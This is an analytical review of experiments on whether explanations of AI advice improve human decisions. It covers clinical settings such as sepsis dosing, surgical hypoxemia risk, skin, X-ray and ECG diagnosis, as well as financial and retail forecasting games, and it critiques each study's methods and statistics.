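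The participants also differed in how familiar they were with the task. Intensive-care doctors routinely set fluid doses, whereas few nurses have to estimate the percentage chance of a future heart attack from a list of old diagnoses. Chen and colleagues found that people agree with a model more when they have no intuitions about the task, and that may have happened here. In Panigutti and colleagues' study, participants who were less familiar with the task gave more weight to the bare prediction.

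Another weakness of their result is that the formula ignores the direction of each move. It gives a score of 0.5 both to a person who goes from 60 percent to 80 and to one who goes from 60 to 40, even though the second has moved away from the advice. With only 28 people and one patient per condition, a few such cases could affect the result.

The form of the explanation probably matters as well. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) compared a model's result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice most readily when it came with both, though greater acceptance helps patients only if the advice is right. Trust and satisfaction rose with acceptance, whereas the usefulness ratings in the dosing experiment predicted nothing.

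### Taking part of the advice

The think-aloud recordings suggest a reason why agreement stayed flat. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted their participants into four patterns of use.

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own assessment |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took up some parts of a recommendation and rejected, adjusted or delayed others |
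| Consider | 3 | Followed a recommendation completely or dismissed it |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

The larger group of clinicians negotiated, although most research on reliance assumes that everyone behaves like the three in the "consider" row. One clinician agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another accepted the vasopressor, then added fluids after noticing that the patient hadn't received any. A score based on full agreement counts both clinicians as rejecting the advice, although the advice clearly affected at least the second.

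An explanation could therefore change which part of a recommendation people accept without changing the rate of agreement. One clinician gave up a plan to restart vasopressors because the chart of alternatives showed that very few others had done so. This influence came from other clinicians' habits, not the model's reasoning, and could lead a clinician to drop a good idea as easily as a bad one.

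Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest thing to appropriate reliance when no answer is clearly right. People who negotiate keep several reasonable treatments in mind and can override the part of the advice that conflicts with something they know about the patient. This is plausible, but the study can't show that negotiated treatments were any better for patients. The researchers also noticed that participants tended to bring a fixed level of trust or scepticism to the model and rarely adjusted it to the type of patient, which appropriate reliance requires.

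Eleven of the 24 said that they would want to examine the patient next. One would settle a disagreement with the model about fluids by raising the patient's legs and using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. This checks the dose much better than a chart of SHAP values does, because it tests the recommendation on the patient. It fits Fok and Weld's view that people need a way to verify the answer, and suggests that sometimes the most useful thing a screen could show alongside a dose is the name of a quick bedside test.

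### A risk score that always came with its reasons

Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) tested a system called Prescience in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*. During an operation, Prescience estimates the risk that the patient's blood oxygen will fall to 92 percent or lower in the next five minutes. They developed it with records from 53,126 procedures at two hospitals.

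Prescience shows how a patient's risk compares with normal and how much each factor contributes. In one example, a high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4 and all other factors by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplied them by 0.75. Together, these factors raised the odds to about 2.4 times the usual level.

Five anaesthetists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk, with Prescience's help on about half of the cases and without it on the rest. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

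| Task | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation: low oxygen at any point | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During the operation: low oxygen in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The improvement is large, but the anaesthetists always saw the score and its reasons together, so the score alone could account for all of it, as in the experiment on heart-muscle disease. An anaesthetist who ignored the reasons and copied the model's score would have achieved 0.81 on the second task, better than the five did with the full display. When they moved their estimate away from the model's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The reasons didn't help them spot the model's mistakes well enough to make overruling it worthwhile.

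The participants only had to estimate a risk, so the test also couldn't show whether the reasons led to better action. An anaesthetist who learns that shallow breaths are driving the risk can adjust the ventilator, but one who sees only the figure 2.4 can't tell from it what to do.

Acting on the model's reasons can also be dangerous, because an attribution doesn't identify a cause. Lundberg and colleagues note that about 20 percent of the prediction depends on drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls, and infer that many episodes may be preventable, but that doesn't follow from the attribution alone. The model also associates very high levels of inhaled oxygen with more risk, which the researchers suspect reflects differences between patients. Anaesthetists presumably give more oxygen to patients they are already worried about. Someone who thought the high oxygen was causing the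 risk might turn it down.

The paper also estimates that Prescience could help doctors anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States. This assumes that they now anticipate 15 percent of episodes and would anticipate 30 percent with help, figures extrapolated from five people watching recordings. About a third of the moments they saw came just before a drop in oxygen. Such moments are much rarer in ordinary surgery, where most warnings would be easier to dismiss as false alarms.

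### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

None of these experiments could show whether an explanation helps people reject bad advice. Panigutti and colleagues used only correct predictions, the two experiments with the AI Clinician had no agreed right answer, and the Prescience experiment had no comparison group for the model's errors. A team at Imperial College London, including the researchers behind the dosing experiment, came closer by simulating an intensive-care room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

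Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report the decisions of all 38 participating physicians. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and vasopressor. They then saw a recommendation on a large screen and could change the prescription. The researchers had written the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. They always showed a safe one first to establish some trust.

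The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. They would have stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92 percent for unsafe recommendations also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Counting them is reasonable in a hospital where a senior colleague is available. *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, by Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, also found that intensive-care staff often sought a colleague's confirmation when unsure. Even so, about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead with neither a stop nor a second opinion.

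Stopping a dangerous dose is also a fairly crude test. The weight physicians gave the advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, so a physician could have refused the full unsafe dose and still moved their own prescription partway towards it. When a recommendation is extreme, even a small weight can change the dose a lot.

The screen showed four explanations at once, one in each corner:

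- a sentence on how much better the model rated its recommended dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five most important readings
- the three past cases that had influenced the model most

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used glasses to track the gaze of 38 physicians, but analysed only the 19 for whom the glasses worked properly. It counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Physicians fixated on the screen an average of 962 times when the AI's advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a significant difference. They fixated on each explanation about 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, which was not clearly different.

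Nagendran and colleagues seem to go too far in attributing the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself. If 94 and 75 are averages for a single explanation, as the wording suggests, the four explanations together drew 76 more fixations when the advice was unsafe, nearly a third of the increase for the whole screen. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference for each explanation anywhere between four fewer fixations and 42 more. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect a difference, so the explanations may have drawn no extra attention or quite a lot.

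The time people spent looking at an explanation was also unrelated to how useful they rated it. The past cases were rated the least useful of the four explanations, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but drew the most attention relative to the space they took up. They were mostly text, which takes longer to read than a chart, so people may have looked at them longer only because they needed more time to read them.

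The most serious limitation, which more participants wouldn't fix, is that each patient's four explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a faithful explanation of a bad recommendation helps people reject it. It also had no condition without explanations, so the 83 percent figure isn't evidence for or against them. The researchers suggest a design with six conditions, in which safe and unsafe advice would each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

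They also admit several smaller problems. The four explanations appeared together, so their effects can't be separated. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and physicians might catch fewer borderline errors. The study used a large television, unlike the screens in most hospitals. The physicians with usable gaze data were less experienced than the full group (32 percent were senior, compared with 55 percent).

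The physicians evidently recognised most of the dangerous doses. They didn't look back at the monitor or the chart more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice, so they probably weren't reassessing the patient. The simplest explanation is that they compared the recommendation with the dose they had prescribed a few minutes earlier. If so, they caught the unsafe doses because they had formed their own opinion first, and this would work only when the recommended dose was clearly different from their own.

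### Recent studies with hospital data

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes an experiment with the comparison that Prescience lacked. Eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 patients in three conditions: unaided, with the model's dose, and with the dose and an explanation. An expert panel's doses served as the reference, and a clinician's dose counted as agreeing if it changed in the same direction and was within 20 percent of the panel's. The panel's doses are a practical substitute for a known right answer. They would also let researchers check whether the explanation made clinicians more or less likely to follow the model when it disagreed with the panel. With only eight clinicians, though, one person's habits can shift the result considerably.

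In anaesthesia, the evidence still comes mostly from replayed cases. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reviewed research published up to March 2026 and found that SHAP had become the dominant explanation method. It lists the lack of prospective trials and of any standard way to evaluate explanations among the field's critical gaps. Lundberg and colleagues had called for trials of Prescience during live operations nearly nine years earlier.

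## Larger experiments with medical images and written explanations

Experiments with signals have been small. Eight people scored the sleep recordings, five anaesthetists tried Prescience, and the dosing experiment, the largest, had 86 doctors. Samples of that size can easily miss an effect of a few percentage points, especially on the minority of cases where the model is wrong. Researchers can recruit far more people when each case fits on one screen, such as a photograph, an X-ray or a short patient description. Several of these larger experiments also tested explanations written by language models, which most of the signal experiments did not.

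### Written reasons for a prescription

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students in China each answered 15 exam questions. Each question described a patient and asked which of five drugs to prescribe. The students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The advice was right 73 percent of the time. Half of the students also saw the reasons for the advice. For a man with a previous heart attack and high blood fats, for example, the explanation used his test results to justify prescribing a statin.

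Accuracy in this experiment is the share of points placed on the right drug. When the advice was right, the reasons raised accuracy from 87.4 to 93.7 percent, a gain of 6.3 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 7.7). When the advice was wrong, the reasons lowered accuracy from 14.3 to 9.4 percent, a loss of 4.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 8.0). The reasons also made students more certain of their answers, even when the advice was wrong.

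The effect depended on what the student had thought before seeing the advice.

| Student's first choice | Advice | Accuracy without reasons | Accuracy with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| right | wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| right | right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| wrong | wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The top row shows the kind of case used to calculate RAIR, and the second row the kind used to calculate RSR. The reasons raised accuracy by about 14 points in the top row and lowered it by about 14 points in the second. Students evidently became more willing to follow the advice without becoming better at judging it.

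Khanna and colleagues suggest that language models write equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers, and that readers take convincing reasons as a sign that the answer is right. That would explain the results, but they assume in their mathematical model that the reasons are equally convincing.

Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing uncertainty would protect students from wrong advice. Half of the students saw a single recommended drug, and the others saw the model's top two with a probability for each. When the advice was wrong, adding reasons lowered scores by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 with the probabilities. They conclude that the reasons made students falsely certain despite the uncertainty shown. But the standard errors of the two losses are 2.1 and 2.4 points, so the difference between the losses could easily be due to chance. Students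 who saw both probabilities and reasons still did slightly better on wrong advice than those who saw a single recommendation with reasons (11.6 against 7.3 percent).

### Where gains and losses cancel

If the model is right in a share *p* of cases, the average effect of the reasons is

6.3*p* − 4.9(1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44 percent. At the model's actual accuracy of 73 percent, the reasons add 3.3 points on average. Given the uncertainty in the two effects, the break-even point could be anywhere from roughly 27 to 60 percent.

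Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, describes the same 257 students and 3,855 decisions but reports a gain of 4.3 points when the advice was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong, which moves the break-even point to 52 percent. It also gives the average gain as 3.2 points, although its own figures imply 1.9. Leaving out the losses on wrong advice would give 3.2.

The break-even point also depends on which cases the model gets wrong. The averages imply that about 57 percent of the students' first choices were right when the model was right, but only 27 percent when it was wrong. The students and the model tended to fail on the same questions, so on most of the model's errors the students had no right answer to give up. If half of their first choices had been right in both situations, the reasons would have added about 7.3 points when the model was right and taken away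 7.9 when it was wrong, and the model would have had to be right slightly more than half the time to break even. Models that read signals can make the more harmful kind of error, on cases that people would get right. For example, a loose electrode may mislead a model on an ECG that a cardiologist would find easy.

When a system explains only its alarms, the formula should use the share of alarms that are right rather than the model's overall accuracy. PMcardio's heart-attack model caught 92 percent of heart attacks and correctly cleared 81 percent of other patients. In the emergency patients of that study, 58.2 percent of whom had a heart attack, about 87 percent of its alarms would be right. If a clinic used it on 1,000 patients of whom only 50 were having a heart attack, and those two rates held, it would raise 46 true alarms and about 180 false ones. It would still be right about 82 percent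 of patients, but only 20 percent of its alarms would be right, far below the break-even point. Staff who see that many false alarms would probably become harder to persuade, so this example can't be used to estimate how much harm the explanations would do.

### Skin conditions: the public and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with the public and another with physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the marks in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. The model was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and its confidence. Some participants also saw a heat map, some saw similar images with the same label,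 and some read an explanation by the language model GPT-4V.

The table shows how accuracy changed from the participants' unaided level, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

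Compared with the prediction alone, the text added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong. The text therefore raises the average only if the model is right more than about 58 percent of the time. The model was right on 83 percent of the photographs, so the text had the best average even though it did the most harm when the model was wrong. That extra harm was barely statistically significant (p = 0.035), and the differences between the four overall averages were not significant.

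The text rarely described features that weren't there, but more often applied the textbook signs of melanoma to features that were only partly present or hard to see. For example, it described the two halves of one irregular but harmless mole as not matching. Such a description is hard for a layperson to reject because the observation is roughly true and only the conclusion is wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone.

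In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named skin conditions from photographs, typing up to three diagnoses for each. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points, and the prediction with text raised it by 17.7. The physicians did best with only the prediction, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be chance, because its interval runs from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better.

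Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians resisted the model's errors, because wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, since physicians who were right 11.5 percent of the time had very few correct diagnoses to abandon. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. If those cases were no harder than the others, the 153 physicians together would have had about 44 cases in which they were right and the model was wrong. With four kinds of explanation and two orders of presentation, that is five or six cases per condition. Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician relies on the model by replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis.

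A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they answered correctly only when the model did. More students than physicians met this definition, but a weak diagnostician who ignored the model could meet it too.

In one result that favours the text, physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the text (0.49) than when they had no help from the model (0.08). A physician with a better sense of when they might be wrong could order a test or ask a colleague, but the experiment allowed neither.

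### Chest X-rays: visibly wrong reasons

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial of explanations in a situation where they ought to work. In the trial, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the cause of patients' respiratory failure. They were right about 73 percent of the time unaided. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 with heat maps.

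The researchers also deliberately trained models to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Someone who knows that pneumonia is a lung disease could therefore see that the reasons for the wrong outputs were wrong too. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps didn't help them regain it.

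Noticing the highlighted bones may not have been enough. A clinician also has to infer that the model was estimating age and decide that its prediction is therefore worthless. Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, attributes the result partly to clinicians having to work out what an explanation means.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared heat maps with written explanations. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but mostly weren't specialists. Each person judged 80 X-rays: 20 with only the model's finding, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both. The model was right on 70 percent of them. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, not whether it was faithful to the model.

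Across all the cases, the four conditions didn't differ significantly. When the finding was wrong, however, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 points lower than with heat maps alone and 7.3 points lower than with both. Text was most misleading when most of it was correct and only the finding was wrong, and participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the model than with no explanation. They also ranked text as their favourite kind of explanation and heat maps as their least favourite. On average they judged the model to be 17 percent less accurate with heat maps than with text, although its accuracy was the same.

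In this experiment, explanations of wrong findings generally contained less correct information than explanations of right ones, so the assumption that a model's reasons are equally good either way does not always hold. Readers could sometimes use the difference. When good explanations accompanied right findings and poor ones accompanied wrong findings, accuracy with both heat maps and text was 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with heat maps alone. But when good explanations accompanied wrong findings or poor ones accompanied right findings, heat maps did more harm than showing no explanation. A doctor using the system would not have the radiologists' ratings needed to tell these situations apart.

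Participants saw the finding before giving any answer of their own, so the experiment can't provide RAIR or RSR.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of alternatives

The most favourable result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, using a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than the group working alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than the group with the standard answer (0.3 to 14.2).

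Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their data on how people responded to wrong advice don't clearly support this.

| Form of advice | Model's accuracy | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses (first one counted) | 65% | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

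Where the table gives two figures, both are for wrong diagnoses, the first with a correct explanation and the second with an incorrect one. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard answer. They did far worse with the lists, perhaps because seeing five possibilities made them less likely to think of others.

When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 also diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly than it did with the standard answer, which could by itself raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had a significant advantage. But when they kept only the cases on which all three forms were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit. This second analysis discards a lot of data, so it may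 have missed a real effect. The standard answer averaged 63 words and often included a brief reason, so the comparison is mainly between shorter and longer explanations.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, measured the effects of a model's prediction and its explanation separately, using non-medical tasks. In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a grid. They answered alone, again after seeing the model's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent with the model's answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed when the answer appeared, then rose with the explanation.

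Two further experiments gave each group a different kind of help from a model that was right on six items in ten. When the model was wrong on visual puzzles, people who read text written by a language model rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for people who saw the model's probabilities for every option. On written logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, the text helped most. People who read it corrected 47.5 percent of the model's errors, compared with 27.5 percent for those who saw only the model's answer, and accepted more of its right answers.

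Recovery rates on the visual puzzles differed significantly across conditions overall, but each group had only 20 people, so the size of the gap between the text and probability conditions is uncertain. The contrast with the logic questions still fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. An LSAT question is written in words, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the question and find the flaw. To check a written explanation of a visual pattern, the reader first has to translate it back into the picture.

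### How large the average benefit is

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent when they worked alone and 87.7 percent when they saw the model's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further increase was not significant.

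*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a more positive result. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations (p = 0.013). Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), an earlier experiment with 116 clinicians, found that explanations increased both trust and confidence.

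Explanations added 0.8 points for the neurosurgeons, 1.5 in the Michigan trial, 2.8 for the dermatologists and 3.3 for the medical students. The tasks and explanations differ too much for a pooled figure to mean much, but the benefit over the prediction alone seems to be a few points at most. People can improve by that much on average and still catch fewer of the model's errors, as the medical students did.

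Some experiments can't detect that problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made the advice more persuasive would look helpful.

### What carries over to signals

The opposite effects on right and wrong advice probably carry over to time series. They appeared among medical students choosing drugs and laypeople judging moles, and in Siena written explanations also made ECG readers take more good advice while giving up more of their own right answers. The effects need only an explanation that makes the advice more convincing and a reader who can't easily check the answer, so they don't seem to depend on images. Their size is much less certain, because it depends on how skilled the readers are and how often they would have been right on their own when the model is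 wrong.

The findings about heat maps are harder to apply to time series. On a chest X-ray, a doctor can quickly see that a coloured patch lies outside the lungs. On an ECG, almost any coloured stretch contains part of a heartbeat, so few places look obviously wrong. To judge the highlighted stretch, the doctor may have to measure an interval, compare several leads and look at earlier beats. Any help heat maps gave doctors in rejecting wrong findings on X-rays may therefore be smaller on signals such as ECGs.

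The Michigan result is more worrying for signals than for X-rays. Highlighting bones didn't help clinicians reject a diagnosis of pneumonia, so highlighting the breathing channel is unlikely to make a sleep scorer reject an arousal, even though arousals have to show in the brain waves.

Text about signals could work better than text about photographs if it states things readers can measure. *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that writes interpretations of ECGs in this way. Software first measured features such as the time between heartbeats in a large collection of ECGs. Another language model then used those measurements and thresholds from a cardiology textbook to write the examples that ECG-R1 learned from. The interpretations cover rhythm, conduction, chamber size, signs of a blocked artery and salt imbalances before giving a diagnosis. A cardiologist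 could check a stated interval against the trace in seconds, although a correct interval wouldn't prove the diagnosis was right.

Jin and colleagues found that language models other than ECG-R1 often wrote ECG interpretations that sounded professional but contained serious invented findings. Licensed cardiologists judged ECG-R1's interpretations more reliable and more useful, but the experiment did not measure whether physicians made better decisions after reading them. The Siena doctors rated wrong explanations about as highly as right ones, so a physician could rate an interpretation highly and still accept a wrong diagnosis because of it.

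## Experiments with financial and energy forecasts

Researchers tested written explanations of forecasts long before language models could produce them, and they worried mainly that people relied on forecasts too little. *Reliance, trust and heuristics in judgmental forecasting*, a review of research on computer-aided forecasting, found that people widely disregard the computer's advice, especially when the task is complex or the system seems to perform poorly. An explanation therefore counted as successful if it persuaded people to accept the forecast unchanged. This measure makes sense when the forecast is better than the person's own, but an explanation that made a bad forecast convincing would also count as successful.

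### Invented reasons for share prices

Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (decision support system, software that advises decision makers), gave 116 business students 30 charts of weekly share prices. Each chart came with a forecast for the following week, an interval meant to contain the actual price 95 percent of the time, and an explanation. Students could keep or change the forecast and the interval. The explanations were either short or long and either confident or tentative, which made four groups.

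The prices and the explanations for the forecasts were made up. In one example, the price had risen from 3,308 to 4,276 in three weeks, and the forecast was 3,630. The explanation was that a new government subsidy had pushed the price up too far, so it would fall, but both the subsidy and the company were fictional. The forecast came from exponential smoothing, which extends a weighted average of past prices and their recent trend, and it was probably low because the average included older, lower prices. The explanations were plausible but completely unfaithful to how the forecasts were made, so any effect they had came from the story alone.

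| Explanation | Point forecasts changed | Intervals changed | Average change in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, tentative | 42.0% | 50.7% | 15.9% |
| Short, confident | 42.3% | 57.1% | 16.0% |
| Long, tentative | 44.7% | 56.3% | 16.9% |
| Long, confident | 41.3% | 54.2% | 13.7% |

Gönül and colleagues predicted that long explanations would persuade better than short ones, and confident ones better than tentative ones, but the results supported neither prediction. Students who read long, confident explanations changed the width of the intervals least, while those who read short, tentative ones changed the fewest intervals. Even these differences are doubtful, because the significance tests treat the 3,480 decisions as independent, although each student made 30 of them. Three of the four totals in the paper's table also don't match the group sizes in its text, so some labels may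 be mixed up.

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2022), in *Commentary on Making Forecasting More Trustworthy*, cite this experiment as evidence that explanations can reduce adjustments. It cannot support that claim, because every student received an explanation and there was no group without one for comparison. An earlier experiment, which Gönül and colleagues summarise, did find that providing an explanation made people more willing to accept a forecast.

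Forty-seven of the students also rated each explanation. When they rated it misleading, they changed 55 percent of the point forecasts, and their final forecasts were off by an average of 26.6 percent. When they rated it helpful, they changed 27 percent, and the average error was 16.0 percent. Gönül and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people when they seem informative, and that this leads to more accurate forecasts. But half of the series were three times as noisy as the others. On those series the forecasts would have had larger errors and the explanations would have fitted the charts less well, which could produce the same pattern. Students who disliked a forecast may also have given its explanation a lower rating.

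### Trust and the width of an interval

In *Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2013) ran two experiments in which people stated their trust in interval forecasts and could modify them. They trusted the forecasts more when the software explained them, or when it presented the ends of the interval as the best and worst cases. People who lacked trust tended to narrow the intervals, which made the intervals less reliable. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, a 95 percent interval narrowed by a fifth will contain the actual value only about 88 percent of the time.

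People also trusted forecasts less when the series was noisy or had a trend, as Önkal, Gönül and De Baets (2019) report in *Trusting Forecasts*. Lower trust in forecasts of noisy series isn't necessarily appropriate. A noisy series needs a wider interval, but that interval can still contain the actual value 95 percent of the time, as a narrow one can for a smooth series.

The experiments don't establish that explanations prevent harmful changes, even though explanations raised trust and distrust was associated with such changes. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues note in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that participants could state more trust in an explained forecast without moving their own forecasts towards it.

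### Good forecasts that lose money

In finance, it takes a long time to learn from results whether a forecaster deserves trust. Suppose a model correctly predicts whether a share will rise or fall on 55 percent of days. In a month of 20 trading days, it has a 25 percent chance of being wrong more often than right, while someone tossing a coin has a 41 percent chance of being right more often than wrong. An investor would need about 780 daily predictions, or just over three years of trading, to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the model from coin tossing at the usual 5 percent significance level.

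In a 2022 commentary, Goodwin and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants paid for predictions of coin tosses. They add that a single lucky prediction can make forecasters credible even if their overall record is poor. In *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found that some people judge financial advice by signals unrelated to its quality.

A coherent explanation could easily become such a signal. It is available immediately, while a useful track record takes years to build. An explanation that cites a subsidy is equally coherent whether the forecast came from skill or luck. A profit makes the explanation look right, and people can easily blame a loss on events that nobody could have foreseen.

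### One bad day at a lemonade stand

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, tested how explanations affect people before and after an adviser fails. Their 449 online participants ran a virtual lemonade stand for 14 days, for small amounts of real money. Each day they saw a weather forecast that was right 80 percent of the time and chose how many cups to make. From the third day, after choosing, they saw a recommended number and could switch to it.

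The recommendations followed the same rule for everyone, and only the wording around them differed. Some participants read that the recommendation came from a human adviser, and others that it came from an algorithm, with no explanation. The rest read that the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands. Within this last group, some also read that the algorithm used their own sales and market demand, and others that the algorithm was 90 percent certain.

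At first, 73 percent of participants took the advice when it came with the 90 percent figure, compared with about 57 percent for the other versions. For several days the advice matched demand exactly, and by day 7 about 86 percent of all participants took it. That day, with sun in the forecast, the adviser recommended ten cups and nobody bought any. The next day, use fell by 41 percent for the unexplained algorithm, 21 percent for the version with the 90 percent figure, and 16 percent for the version that mentioned the player's own sales.

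Those two differences from the unexplained version only just reached significance (p = 0.045 and 0.050) and were among many comparisons in the paper. Also, fewer people were following the version with the 90 percent figure on day 7, so their number could drop less.

It was sensible to keep following the adviser after one bad day, so the explanations may have reduced under-reliance. But they couldn't have helped anyone tell good advice from bad. No model produced the advice, and on the good days the game used the actual demand as the recommendation. On the bad day, ten cups was a reasonable choice given the forecast, but the weather turned out differently. People who saw the 90 percent figure had a true reason to forgive a failure, since an adviser that is right nine times in ten will sometimes be wrong. The list of inputs contained no information about accuracy, yet it was about as effective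 at keeping people following the adviser.

Participants also offered to pay more for explained advice, even though the explanation was a sentence about data that did not exist. They bid an average of 1.0 game coin (2 US cents) to keep the unexplained algorithm and 1.8 coins to keep the explained ones.

Convenience affected use of the adviser more than any explanation did. On day 11, the game introduced a button that let the adviser decide before participants had entered a number or seen its recommendation. Use rose from 66 percent on day 10 to 94 percent. Pressing the button left participants without the opinion of their own that they would need to notice a bad recommendation.

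### Thirty days of bread orders

Altintas and colleagues tested how people respond to explained advice when outcomes are noisy. Their 609 online participants managed a virtual bread store and ordered loaves each day without knowing the demand. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves in the stable version and between 50 and 950 in the uncertain version. For 30 days, everyone except a control group chose an order, saw what an algorithm recommended, and then kept their own order or switched. Only 8.5 percent of participants earned more than the algorithm.

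In the uncertain version, even a good order looks wrong on most days. An order of 500 loaves, for example, would miss demand by an average of 225 loaves, compared with 25 in the stable version.

| Shown with the recommendation | Recommendations followed | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| General information about AI | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why the algorithm works as it does | 46.5% | 4.19 |
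| How it calculates each order | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both why and how | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Running profit, their own and the algorithm's | 48.2% | 4.84 |

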